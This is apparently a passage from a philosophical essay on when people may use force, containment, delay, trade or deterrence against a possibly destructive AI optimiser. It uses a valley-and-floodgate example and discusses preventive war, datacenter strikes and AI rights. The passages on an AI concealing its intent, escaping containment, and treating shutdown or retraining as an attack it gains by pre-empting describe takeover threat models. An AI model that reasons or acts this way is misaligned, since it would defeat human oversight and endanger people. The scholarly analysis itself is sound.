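Non-violent campaigns have succeeded less often lately. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8 per cent of violent ones. Likely causes of the decline include smaller peak crowds, reliance on street marches rather than strikes, and governments that had learned how to respond.

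The reason non-violence works matters most when the opponent is a machine. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that a non-violent campaign draws in far more people than a guerrilla army can, and gives the government less excuse to shoot. Soldiers, police and officials begin to change sides. A ruler governs through thousands of people who collect taxes, drive trains and carry rifles, and when enough of them stop, he loses power.

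Even the Nazis and their allies depended on people's cooperation in some of the countries they occupied. In 1942 most of Norway's teachers refused to join a fascist teachers' association. Vidkun Quisling's government arrested about a thousand of them and sent many to the Arctic, but it needed people to run the schools, and it gave up within the year. The Jews had no such leverage over the Nazis, because a regime that means to exterminate people loses little when they withdraw their labour. Gandhi's advice to the German Jews therefore had to depend entirely on the pity of onlookers.

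The machine's relation to the valley is moving from the Norwegian case towards the other. Let *d* be the share of its operations that depends on human cooperation, and *w* the share of that cooperation which people withdraw. Its loss is roughly

d × w.

If it buys half its steel from local merchants and four in five of them stop selling, it loses 40 per cent of its supply, which would hurt it badly. But a strong optimiser corrects for disturbances, so it will find ore and build its own furnaces, and *d* will fall. Its copies won't change sides when they see a crowd in the road, because they all want paperclips. The engineers, the merchants and the next town might still change sides, and a strike can do the machine real harm for as long as it needs them. Once *d* reaches zero, it would lose nothing even if all ten thousand residents refused to cooperate with it for ever.

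## The risks of acting: error, escalation and concentrated power

Once the machine no longer needs anyone's cooperation, only force can stop it. The people of the valley have unusually good figures for deciding whether to use force, and they know that nobody outside the valley will be worse off. These conditions make it easy to accept premise 2, that we can make the loss less likely by doing something less morally bad. People planning interventions elsewhere usually know much less, and their actions may cause a disaster as large as the one they fear.

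### How small a chance would be enough

Let *p* be the chance that an agent is destructive, *e* the chance that an intervention stops it, *L* the number of lives lost if nobody stops it, and *C* the number of lives the intervention costs. Intervening saves lives on balance if

p × e × L > C.

Suppose the agent threatens all 8 billion people alive, and an intervention would work half the time and kill 10 million, roughly the number of soldiers who died in the First World War. Dividing both sides by e × L gives

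p > 10 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion) = 0.0025.

By this calculation, a one in 400 chance that the agent is destructive would be enough to justify killing ten million people.

The formula leaves out the chance that the intervention itself causes the catastrophe. An attack on another country's machine might start a nuclear war, or people might hurriedly build a second machine to fight the first and lose control of it. Suppose that acting against a harmless agent carries a 1 per cent chance of killing the same 8 billion. (If the agent is destructive, a disaster of this kind is simply one of the ways the intervention can fail, so *e* already covers it.) The chance that the agent is harmless is 1 − p, and 1 per cent of 8 billion is 80 million, so we should now act only if

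p × 4 billion > 10 million + (1 − p) × 80 million.

Moving the terms with *p* to the left gives p × 4.08 billion > 90 million, so *p* has to exceed about 2.2 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a terrible accident makes the threshold almost nine times higher. The table shows the results for clumsier interventions.

| Chance of causing the same loss if the agent is harmless | Threshold for *p* if the intervention works half the time | Threshold for *p* if it works one time in ten |
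|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 34% |
| 10% | 17% | 51% |

All these figures compare acting now with never acting, but people can often wait and find out more, which gives waiting some option value. Suppose that in a year we will know whether the agent is destructive, though by then an intervention will work only 40 per cent of the time. If the agent is destructive, waiting costs us a tenth of *L* in expectation. If it is harmless, waiting saves the ten million and avoids the 1 per cent risk. Acting now is better only if

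p × 0.1 × 8 billion > (1 − p) × 90 million,

which means that *p* has to exceed about 10 per cent. In the valley nobody will be able to stop the machine a year from now, so waiting that long amounts to never acting.

### Why critics distrust such sums

A common complaint is the problem of tiny chances. With Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future lives at stake, the simple formula tells us to kill ten million people on a chance of about 2 in 10⁵¹. The longer formula behaves better, because the stake appears on both sides. However large *L* becomes, the threshold can't fall below

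0.01 ÷ (0.5 + 0.01),

or about 2 per cent. Enormous stakes therefore justify almost anything only for people who are sure that they can't cause the same loss themselves. I think this is the best reason to distrust anyone who uses the short version.

But the repair makes the answer depend on two small probabilities that nobody has measured. There is no record of how often optimisers turn out to be destructive. If one engineer estimates 4 per cent and another 0.4, there may be no evidence to choose between them, yet the threshold of 2.2 per cent lies between their estimates. We are more likely to misjudge the chance of causing a disaster ourselves, because the people who estimate it often want to act.

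Critics also object that governments could justify many wars in this way. An American general in 1950 might have thought that a later nuclear war would kill 500 million people, and that attacking the Soviet Union immediately would kill 10 million but have a 50 per cent chance of preventing that war. Attacking would then reduce expected deaths if he thought the later war more than 4 per cent likely. A Soviet general with the same beliefs about America would reach the same conclusion. President George W. Bush used this reasoning in his 2002 National Security Strategy, which said "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

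A defender of these sums can answer that refusing to estimate a risk doesn't remove it. Someone who leaves the gate open has acted as though the danger were below some level, even if she never writes that level down. That's true, and it makes the formula useful for working out what a person would have to believe in order to act, though the belief itself has to come from elsewhere.

### Attacking before the threat arrives

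A *pre-emptive* attack responds to an imminent threat, while a *preventive* attack responds to one that may arise later. Closing the gate is preventive, since the machine won't be ready for a year. International law forbids preventive war, and lawyers disagree about whether it allows even pre-emptive attacks.

An attack's imminence matters mainly because it is good evidence that the attack will happen, and it is difficult to say why the timing should matter in itself. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, points out that all defence is against future harm, because nobody can defend themselves against a blow that has already landed. Even someone already attacking you might repent, or collapse with a kidney stone, before harming you. In his *Paralysis Case*, an illness will leave you helpless in a week, and an old enemy has told you that he will kill you then. You have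 found his detailed plans, but he has convinced the police that you are delusional. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if that really is your only defence.

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, also allows states to strike before an attack is imminent, but only against what he calls a sufficient threat. The enemy must show a clear intention to injure and be actively preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. The paperclip maximiser threatening the valley is certainly preparing, and waiting is certainly dangerous, but an agent that gains by seeming friendly will not make its intention clear, so the engineers have to infer it.

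Others think it is dangerous to let everybody attack preventively. David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) defends the ban on striking first as a rule that prevents wars, with exceptions only against rogue states that pose serious threats. Without the rule, he says, two rivals become threats to each other because each may attack on suspicion. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which I may have to shoot my rival in self-defence to stop him shooting me in self-defence.

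Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that if nations generally don't strike first, each can safely wait, which gives its rivals less reason to fear it. But if a powerful state announces that it will attack its enemies before they attack, it gives them good reason to attack sooner. This reasoning applies only when the enemy's plans depend on ours, so Shue makes an exception for what he calls predatory terrorists, who will try to kill us whatever we do.

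Our actions can affect when a paperclip maximiser attacks, even though it looks like a perfect case of Shue's exception because nothing we do will change its goal. A maximiser that is doing well out of peace has reason to wait. If it learns that the council means to destroy it next month, it has nothing to gain from peace and will fight now, even with a one-in-fifty chance of winning. Shue sees this danger with human governments, where the threat of attack may make a complacent enemy desperate. The people of the valley would do better to close the gate without warning than to threaten to close it.

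A public threat would also frighten other agents. Shue thinks a preventive policy must make unmistakably clear whom it threatens, and that a list with too many names is as dangerous as one with too few. Harmless machines and their owners would have to wonder whether they were on the list. If some of those machines could fight back, the valley would have made new enemies.

McMahan also objects, on grounds of justice, that a target that has done nothing yet may not be liable to attack. He imagines a five-year-old whose genes make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. Perhaps we may keep the child away from other people for life, but we would be wronging him, and we would owe him as normal and happy a life as we could arrange. The enemy in the Paralysis Case is different, because by drawing up his plans he has already begun a sequence of acts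 that will end in murder.

What the engineers found therefore matters. If they found the machine's plans for dismantling the valley, it is like the enemy. If they know only that it has the kind of goal that leads to such plans, it is more like the child, and if it is a person, it will have a claim to compensation for whatever they do to it. Building a new power source is a borderline case, because it is a step towards taking the valley but also something an ordinary factory controller might do to avoid power cuts.

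The people who build a dangerous machine usually don't want to hurt anybody. Both Walzer's test and Luban's exception are about states that intend harm, and Luban excludes threats whose seriousness doesn't depend on the target's deliberate acts. A government that deliberately builds an AI it sincerely believes is safe doesn't intend any harm the AI does. An attack on its laboratory would kill people who are in some ways less blameworthy than conscripts in an unjust war. Such an attack would be easier to justify as the lesser evil than as self-defence against a wrongdoer.

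Anyone who wants a complete ban on preventive force has to explain why outsiders may help a country under attack. *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts* argues that those who defend such help must also defend some preventive force.

### The evidence from past alarms

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might use them or give them to terrorists. The invaders found no such weapons. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies reported deaths, has recorded well over 100,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion. In the formula's terms, the governments set *p* far too high and *C* far too low.

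Those who invaded Iraq had plenty of information about the enemy, at least by the standards of the valley. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and inspectors had been there for years. McMahan adds that the three main charges against Iraq were that it had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and often threatened its enemies. All three were also true of the United States, which would not have accepted that Iraq could attack it on those grounds. After the weapons failed to appear, an American official said that the real issue was Iraq's capability, since Saddam had kept a "coterie" of scientists. Shue guessed that at least half the governments in the world have scientists who could build a nuclear weapon. Having such scientists was therefore not good evidence against Iraq.

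The political scientist Richard Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, looked for a past preventive war that was right to fight and couldn't find one. Many people cite Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 as one. McMahan thinks the case for that attack is very strong, partly because Israel chose a Sunday, when the French engineers were away, and so, he says, killed no one. Other accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died. Betts doubts that the raid worked, because Iraq wasn't yet close to building a plant to make bomb fuel, and it had one within a decade. The raid may have spurred the programme on.

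Betts's best example of a preventive war that should have been fought is a French attack on Germany in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. But the Rhineland was German territory, and nobody then foresaw how terrible the next war would be. In the early 1950s, by contrast, several prominent Americans did expect a third world war and thought Stalin was another Hitler. Some of them wanted to attack first, but Stalin died within a few years. In the 1960s other American officials considered destroying China's nuclear plants, but in the 1970s China became a tacit ally. Betts concludes that whoever wants to strike first bears the burden of proof, because the costs of starting a war are certain and the enemy's attack is not.

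Betts's history is persuasive about governments, which change their leaders and their minds, and which deterrence can restrain because they have something to lose. A paperclip maximiser will not age and die, or reconcile with its rivals. Betts also doesn't discuss a bias in the historical record. Historians can write about an unnecessary war, but nobody would be left to write about a decision to wait that killed everyone. Our survival after past restraint is therefore weaker evidence for restraint than it looks, at least where extinction is the danger.

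### Making both sides answer for their mistakes

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, think preventive force can be justified, but only under rules that make states answerable for error. Under their proposal, states that want to act must present their evidence to the UN Security Council and agree beforehand to an impartial review of their actions. They would face penalties if the review found that the danger was imaginary or the force excessive, and states that blocked action would face penalties if the danger proved real. If the Council refused, the states that wanted to act could take their case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Because powerful states might refuse to pay compensation, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that they could deposit money in advance. They think Iraq strengthened the case for such a scheme, because false claims about weapons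 make later warnings harder to believe.

The scheme's great merit is that people have to defend a decision to refuse. In the valley, a council member who votes to leave the gate open would have to record her reasons, just like a member who votes to close it. The scheme should also discourage exaggeration by people who want a war for other reasons.

Public hearings and penalties for wrong decisions are less suited to dealing with an optimiser. If the council wrongly closes the gate, the farmers' families can sue. If it wrongly leaves the gate open, the machine takes the valley and nobody is left to enforce a penalty. Members who fear being blamed therefore have more reason to worry about acting than about refusing, even though wrongly refusing does more damage. Public hearings also give the machine notice. A closed hearing would avoid this, but the accused could not answer the charge and the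 public could not check it.

### When anyone can act alone

So far the decision has belonged to one body. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study what happens when several parties can each take a step alone and all of them want what is best for everyone. They assume that each party estimates the value of the step with some random error. The party whose estimate is highest decides the matter, since it goes ahead while the others hold back. If the step is a bad idea, and each of *N* parties wrongly thinks it good with probability *r*, the chance that at least one takes it is

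1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

If five parties each err independently 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten parties it is 65 per cent. The risk comes from letting the most mistaken party decide, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other landowners could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants stripped huge areas of farmland.

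The curse also works in reverse when any party can veto a good step. If closing the gate is right but needs the agreement of all five committee members, and each independently and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the time, the gate stays open in 41 per cent of cases. Requiring unanimity is therefore no safer than letting anyone act, because it makes the opposite mistake more likely. If a majority decides, the gate stays open only when at least three members are wrong, which happens in about 0.9 per cent of cases.

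This figure assumes that the members err independently. If all five have read the same faulty report, a vote corrects very little. Similarly, several governments' intelligence services believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction partly because of each other's reports.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They can share their reasoning, defer to a law or a vote, or ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. Suppose an agent is as likely as not to be destructive, and each of five experts independently judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If one expert says it is destructive and four say it is not, the odds that it is destructive are 1 to 729. The lone expert should conclude that he is probably wrong, even if he felt sure before he heard from the others.

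But if two say yes and three say no, the odds that the agent is destructive are one to nine, a 10 per cent chance. That is well above the 2.2 per cent threshold, so the group may have reason to act even though most of its members think the agent harmless. A group that treats a vote on whether the agent is destructive as a vote on whether to intervene will wait too often when the stakes are very unequal.

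Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle of conformity might have done badly in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the lone rebels who were right and forget those who were wrong, and that a vote among everyone affected might have favoured Ellsberg. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses the same admission against the principle. I think the essay is right about dissent and leaks, where a mistake usually does limited damage and other people can respond. Those cases are poor evidence about bombing a laboratory or flooding a farm.

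The valley is partly protected from a mistaken closure because turning the wheel takes twelve people. But if even 1 per cent of ten thousand residents wrongly believe that the gate should close, that is a hundred people, far more than the twelve needed. The council would be wise to lock the gatehouse and then decide by vote, and it should leave the gate open if it hasn't decided by the deadline.

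### Shutting down AI by force

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that this was far too little. He thought that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and for governments to track the specialised chips that such runs need. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. He has since stressed that he meant enforcement of an agreement by states, and that he opposes violence by individuals.

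*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a treaty to control AI chips. Countries would gather the most advanced chips in places that inspectors could monitor, and nobody could keep more than a handful elsewhere. The book suggests a limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. Signatories would first use diplomacy and sabotage against a forbidden data centre, but would bomb it if nothing else worked, even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

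The treaty avoids some of the objections to preventive war. A limit on chips is much clearer than a list of rogue states, so a government can easily tell whether it is a target and how to stop being one, which is what Shue asks for. A decision by many countries also avoids the unilateralist's curse. The curse is itself an argument for such a treaty. If five laboratories can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one builds it is again 41 per cent. If everyone else stands aside, the most optimistic laboratory decides for the whole world. Letting each country bomb on its own judgement would bring the curse back, because the most frightened government would then decide whether to attack.

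Whether to intervene then depends on the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares put *p* close to one if someone builds such a machine with present methods, and at that probability even a clumsy intervention with a 10 per cent chance of causing disaster is justified. Someone who puts *p* at 5 per cent should support an intervention that works half the time and has a 1 per cent chance of causing the same loss, but should oppose it if that chance is 5 per cent. The risk of escalation is hard to dismiss, because a nuclear war could cause a loss fairly close to the one the treaty exists to prevent. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

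How well a strike on a data centre works depends heavily on which countries have signed an international agreement. If one data centre of many is destroyed, the others keep running and their owners learn to hide them. If nearly every country with advanced chips has signed, a strike on the only one that hasn't could achieve a good deal, though by then trade sanctions might achieve as much. Force is a poor substitute for an agreement and is most useful for enforcing one that most countries already want.

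Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to a more extreme idea, which Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*. In a pivotal act, a single team that has built a powerful AI uses it to stop everybody else, for instance by destroying their chips. In his 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argues that merely planning such an act does harm. Other developers who suspect the plan have reason to race ahead or attack first, and the team has reason to hide what it is doing from its own staff and the public. Shue describes the same circle among states. Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act is faulty, because it moves from the claim that somebody must stop dangerous projects to the claim that one team must do so alone, when many people and institutions could achieve the same result together.

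A believer in pivotal acts might reply that institutions have been too slow and that a team can't wait for them. Ellsberg could have made the same empirical claim. The argument is weaker for a team with an untested AI, because the team must be right both that its rivals' machines are dangerous and that its own isn't.

### Who holds the power afterwards

Stopping every dangerous project requires the ability to find each one and overpower whoever is running it. After 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War, wanted an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons. He thought the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. His plan was meant to prevent a nuclear war, but it would have left one group of countries in command of all the others.

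The AI treaty would start more mildly, with inspections of large buildings. But researchers keep finding ways to train a given system with fewer chips, so the limit on chips would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to search smaller places. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers where this could lead. He imagines a technology so cheap that anyone could use it to destroy a city, and discusses whether the only protection might be to make everybody wear a device that films and records them all day. He acknowledges that such a system could give a tyrant great power.

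We can add this danger to the calculation. Suppose that the body set up to stop the agent has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny over everyone, and that we think this half as bad as the loss of 8 billion lives. The expected cost of acting rises by 1 per cent of *L*, or 80 million, whether or not the agent is destructive. The condition becomes

p × 4 billion > 10 million + (1 − p) × 80 million + 80 million,

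and the threshold rises from 2.2 to about 4.2 per cent. The figures are invented, but if the two kinds of disaster are anything like as bad as each other, a small risk of tyranny matters about as much as a small risk of accident.

The Roman republic dealt with emergencies by appointing a dictator for up to six months. This worked for a long time, until Sulla took the office without a fixed limit and Caesar eventually took it for life. Emergency powers against destructive optimisers are harder to limit, because destroying one machine doesn't end the danger, and the protector can always point to the next as a reason to keep power. Carlsmith's worry about rulers who never find the right time to share power applies to such protectors too.

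Leaving an optimiser alone can also concentrate power. If it wins, it will hold more power than any dictator has, and a company that owned an obedient one might hold almost as much. The danger of tyranny is therefore a stronger objection to interventions that create permanent new powers than to ones like the floodgate, which gives nobody control over the valley once the machine has stopped.

The people who bear the risk often have no say in it. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) draws on work in the ethics of risk to argue that exposing people to a risk is worse when they haven't agreed to it, and worse still when others make the decision and get the benefit. He thinks it is especially hard to justify risking great harm to some people for what he calls a *pure benefit*, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. We may drive a little too fast to get an injured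 stranger to hospital, but we may not endanger pedestrians to make someone's pleasure more intense.

On this view, the two harms that an optimiser might do call for different treatment. Countries that risk a war to stop an agent from killing everyone are protecting the people they endanger, along with everybody else. If the agent is peaceful and would fill distant galaxies with paperclips, they are endangering people now for the sake of happy lives that would otherwise never begin. Knutsson doubts that a lack of such lives is a disaster. Even someone who disagrees could accept that bombing people to prevent it needs far more justification than bombing people to prevent extinction.

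### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The formula gives equal weight to deaths from acting and deaths from waiting, but some mistakes leave more room for recovery than others. If the valley closes the gate on a harmless factory controller, forty people die needlessly, but the survivors can compensate the families, rebuild the farms and stop trusting those engineers. If it leaves the gate open to a maximiser, nobody in the valley survives to learn from the mistake. This difference supports acting, and would do so even if the two expected losses were somewhat closer.

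The size of the stakes is a much weaker reason to act when the intervention itself could end in a nuclear war or a permanent tyranny. Acting wrongly and failing to act could then both be irreversible, so the stakes no longer favour either. The choice depends on whether the intervention is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. For someone who thinks the agent is 5 per cent likely to be destructive, an intervention that works half the time has a 2.5 per cent chance of saving everybody. If it also has a 3 per cent chance of ruining everything when the agent is harmless, the overall chance of causing that ruin is 2.85 per cent. The intervention then does more harm than good on average, however high the stakes are.

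A false alarm can also destroy something valuable. If a harmless agent would have saved 100 million lives by curing diseases, and the intervention would stop it half the time, the threshold rises from 2.2 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. An intervention that only delays the agent does less harm, because people can lift a ban once they know more, but the cures would come too late for those who die in the meantime.

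People may never find out which mistake they made. Once the machine is under water, the engineers can't see what it would have done, and the council can always claim that it saved ten thousand lives. People still argue about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Before acting, the people of the valley should therefore write down what their engineers expect to find in the wreck if the engineers are right, so that somebody can check.

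Premise 2 holds in the valley mainly because a flood that drowns forty farmers can't grow into something that kills everyone. Applying the premise to a threat against the whole world requires showing that the harm from intervening is limited in the same way, or that the intervention is much less likely to go catastrophically wrong than to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares can show this if they are right about how likely the danger is. A government bombing a rival's laboratory alone and on mere suspicion almost certainly can't.

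## Courses between standing aside and attack

A government that can't justify bombing a laboratory can still refuse it chips, inspect it, trade with it on conditions or penalise it if its machine misbehaves. Arguments about destructive optimisers often leave out these options, as the people of the valley do when they ask only whether to close the floodgate. Some of these options amount to standing aside unless people are ready to act when the agent breaks the terms.

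### Containing and delaying

The valley could contain the machine by letting it run but limiting what it can reach. Guards could ration its steel, keep it off the telephone lines and make sure that its only power comes from a turbine they can stop. Containment doesn't depend on the machine's goodwill, but it works only while the machine is too weak to get out, and an optimiser will try to get around any limit that hinders its goal. The council should therefore decide in advance which breach would lead it to shut the machine down. If the guards find a new cable running out of the mill and only report it, they are standing aside.

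Delay works if the machine can't secretly make up the lost time, and if people use that time. Suppose the council holds up the machine's steel while builders raise a levee around the lower farms, so that closing the gate will drown nobody. This sounds obviously right. But if the machine spends the same weeks making itself harder to stop, the levee may cost more lives than it saves. Protecting the forty farmers is worth a fall in the gate's chance of success of only

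40 ÷ (0.9 × 10,000) = 0.0044,

or less than half a percentage point. Someone who thinks killing is ten times worse than letting die would accept a fall of 4.4 points. If nobody builds the levee, the delay has achieved nothing except a later deadline.

### The true prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky describes the awkward structure of bargaining in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). In the usual story, two accomplices are held in separate cells, and each gains by testifying against the other. Yudkowsky thinks this story misleads people because it asks them to pretend to be selfish, and they can't. Most of us don't want our accomplice to spend three years in prison, so the numbers in the story don't match our real preferences.

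He therefore replaces the accomplice with something we don't care about. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humans can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which wants S for paperclips and feels neither pleasure nor pain. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each has one chance to seize more of S for itself, but doing so destroys some of it.

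| | Maximiser shares | Maximiser seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans share | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans seize | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the other side does, humans save a billion more lives by seizing, and the maximiser gains one more paperclip. Seizing hardly feels like a betrayal here, since sharing would mean giving up a billion lives for two paperclips. But the maximiser doesn't care how we feel about the exchange, and if both sides seize, one billion people live instead of the two billion who would live if both shared.

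One reader concluded that we must defect, meaning seize. Yudkowsky answered, "I didn't say I would defect." Sharing makes sense if the maximiser's choice depends closely enough on ours. Let *a* be the chance that it shares if we are going to share, and *b* the chance that it shares if we are going to seize. Sharing saves 2*a* billion people on average and seizing saves 1 + 2*b* billion, so sharing is better if

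a − b > ½.

Two copies of the same program would easily meet this condition, because each does whatever the other does. Two strangers who could read each other's minds might meet it too. If we and the maximiser can't inspect each other's thinking, we have little reason to think that *a* and *b* differ, and seizing is the better choice. The people of the valley are in a slightly better position, because they deal with their machine every day and can reward or punish what it does.

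### What trade could change

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein expect humans and advanced AIs to face a similar dilemma on a much larger scale. They consider an AI that wants something people don't want, can plan ahead and is strong enough to have some chance of escaping control. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack. The payoffs they assign to these choices are made up.

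| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this model, a successful attacker takes resources the other side would have used, attacking is better than defending, and a war in which both attack destroys the most. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with a payoff of 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, even if neither hates the other.

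Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, they argue, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can, and a court could do nothing worse to it. A peace treaty fails because if one side breaks it by destroying the other, nobody is left to sue.

Perhaps people could give the AI a right not to be switched off but still make it work for them. In the model, this could leave the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500, so the AI prefers obeying to fighting and humans prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. This result depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that 3,999 satisfies both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The AI also has little reason to trust people to keep a promise when breaking it would leave them better off.

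Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. Trade also creates value, whereas a right not to be switched off only moves value from one side to the other. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent.

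Mutual attack is still stable in this model, because nobody gains by trading with an opponent who is about to strike. They think the rewards of trade will draw both sides away from it, but this depends on how much trade they expect. Let *V* be the total that each side will gain from trade, and *q* the chance that the other side attacks at once. Trading is better than attacking if

(1 − q) × (V − 5,000) > 1,000 × q.

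Each side has to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the other won't attack when 1,667 deals are still to come, but only slightly more than half sure when 2,000 are. A little extra trade therefore makes peace much easier to keep, though two frightened parties could still fight when both had much to gain from trading.

The model also leaves out the chance that trade will end. If each deal has a chance *h* of being the last, trade is worth 3 ÷ *h* on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if *h* is higher than this, no number of deals is enough. In the valley, trade is likely to end after a year, because the machine will no longer need its neighbours.

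In the model, an attacker loses what it earned by trading. An AI that attacks after a thousand deals gets 5,000 in total, the same as if it had attacked without trading. A real paperclip maximiser could keep its earnings, use them to prepare, and then attack.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and Israelis whom researchers allowed to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. However, Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Unlike a maximiser, the people in these cases also wanted many things besides victory.

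### What the weaker side can offer or threaten

Trade with an optimiser lasts only if people have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein use *comparative advantage* to argue that this could be true even if an AI does everything better than we can. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the job better, because its chips are more valuable when they are looking for primes.

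The argument works if the AI runs short of chips, which people don't need to survive. If it runs short of energy, feeding a human repairman uses up energy it wants. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. A paperclip maximiser is more like the AI that is short of energy, because it wants metal and energy, and people live on land that contains both.

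People can also deter the machine by making victory less valuable. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 per cent of the original total to each side, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. If a war destroyed nothing, a maximiser would attack once its chance of winning, *p*, exceeded the share *s* that peace would bring it. If a war would destroy a share *c* of the spoils, it gains by attacking only if

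p × (1 − c) > s.

A machine that expects a tenth of the valley's materials from peace gains more by attacking only if its chance of winning is better than even, assuming the residents can ruin four fifths of the materials. If it is certain to win, the residents must be able to ruin more than nine tenths to make peace the better choice for it.

Deterrence could work on a paperclip maximiser, even though it feels no fear, because it can compare how many paperclips it expects from attacking and from holding back. But it must believe that people will carry out the threat, and they may gain nothing by doing so once they have lost. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Such a system might go off by accident, or lead the AI to attack before the system was finished. If everyone, including the AI, knows that nobody would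 carry out the threat, then making it amounts to standing aside.

Both trade and deterrence fail against an AI that can win easily and needs nothing from us. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and also that property and contract rights could help an AI become that strong. They would therefore deny it rights to copy itself, to improve itself without supervision and to keep its activities private, and would punish violations much more severely than the immediate harm seems to deserve. They argue that rights at worst delay a war that would otherwise happen at once, but admit that a delayed war can be far more dangerous, because humans might have won the earlier one. Bargaining with an AI amounts to standing aside if the bargain lets it safely become strong enough to no longer need one.

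### Shared law and shared values

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future AIs will share human values. If you had to move to another country, you would probably ask whether you could earn a living there, whether things were cheap and whether the law would protect you from thieves and murderers, rather than compare its citizens' answers to a survey about values. He thinks that when machines become far more capable than people, we will be more like someone choosing where to retire. We won't have much to sell, but we could live comfortably on our savings if the machines respected our property.

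In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that worrying about machines' values distracts us from keeping the peace, though he doesn't claim that machines are harmless or that their values make no difference. He proposes that humans and machines live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and settle their disputes through the same institutions. Under this arrangement, an agent may want whatever it likes as long as it obeys the law.

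Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, agrees with part of this. Outsiders can check whether a company gave its workers proper breaks much more easily than whether it cares about them, so most people will prefer laws for AIs, as they do for companies. But she thinks shared values would be far better in principle. She contrasts trading with the world economy with having a world economy whose dearest wish was to please us. If one AI were going to control everything almost immediately, its values would be the right thing to worry about.

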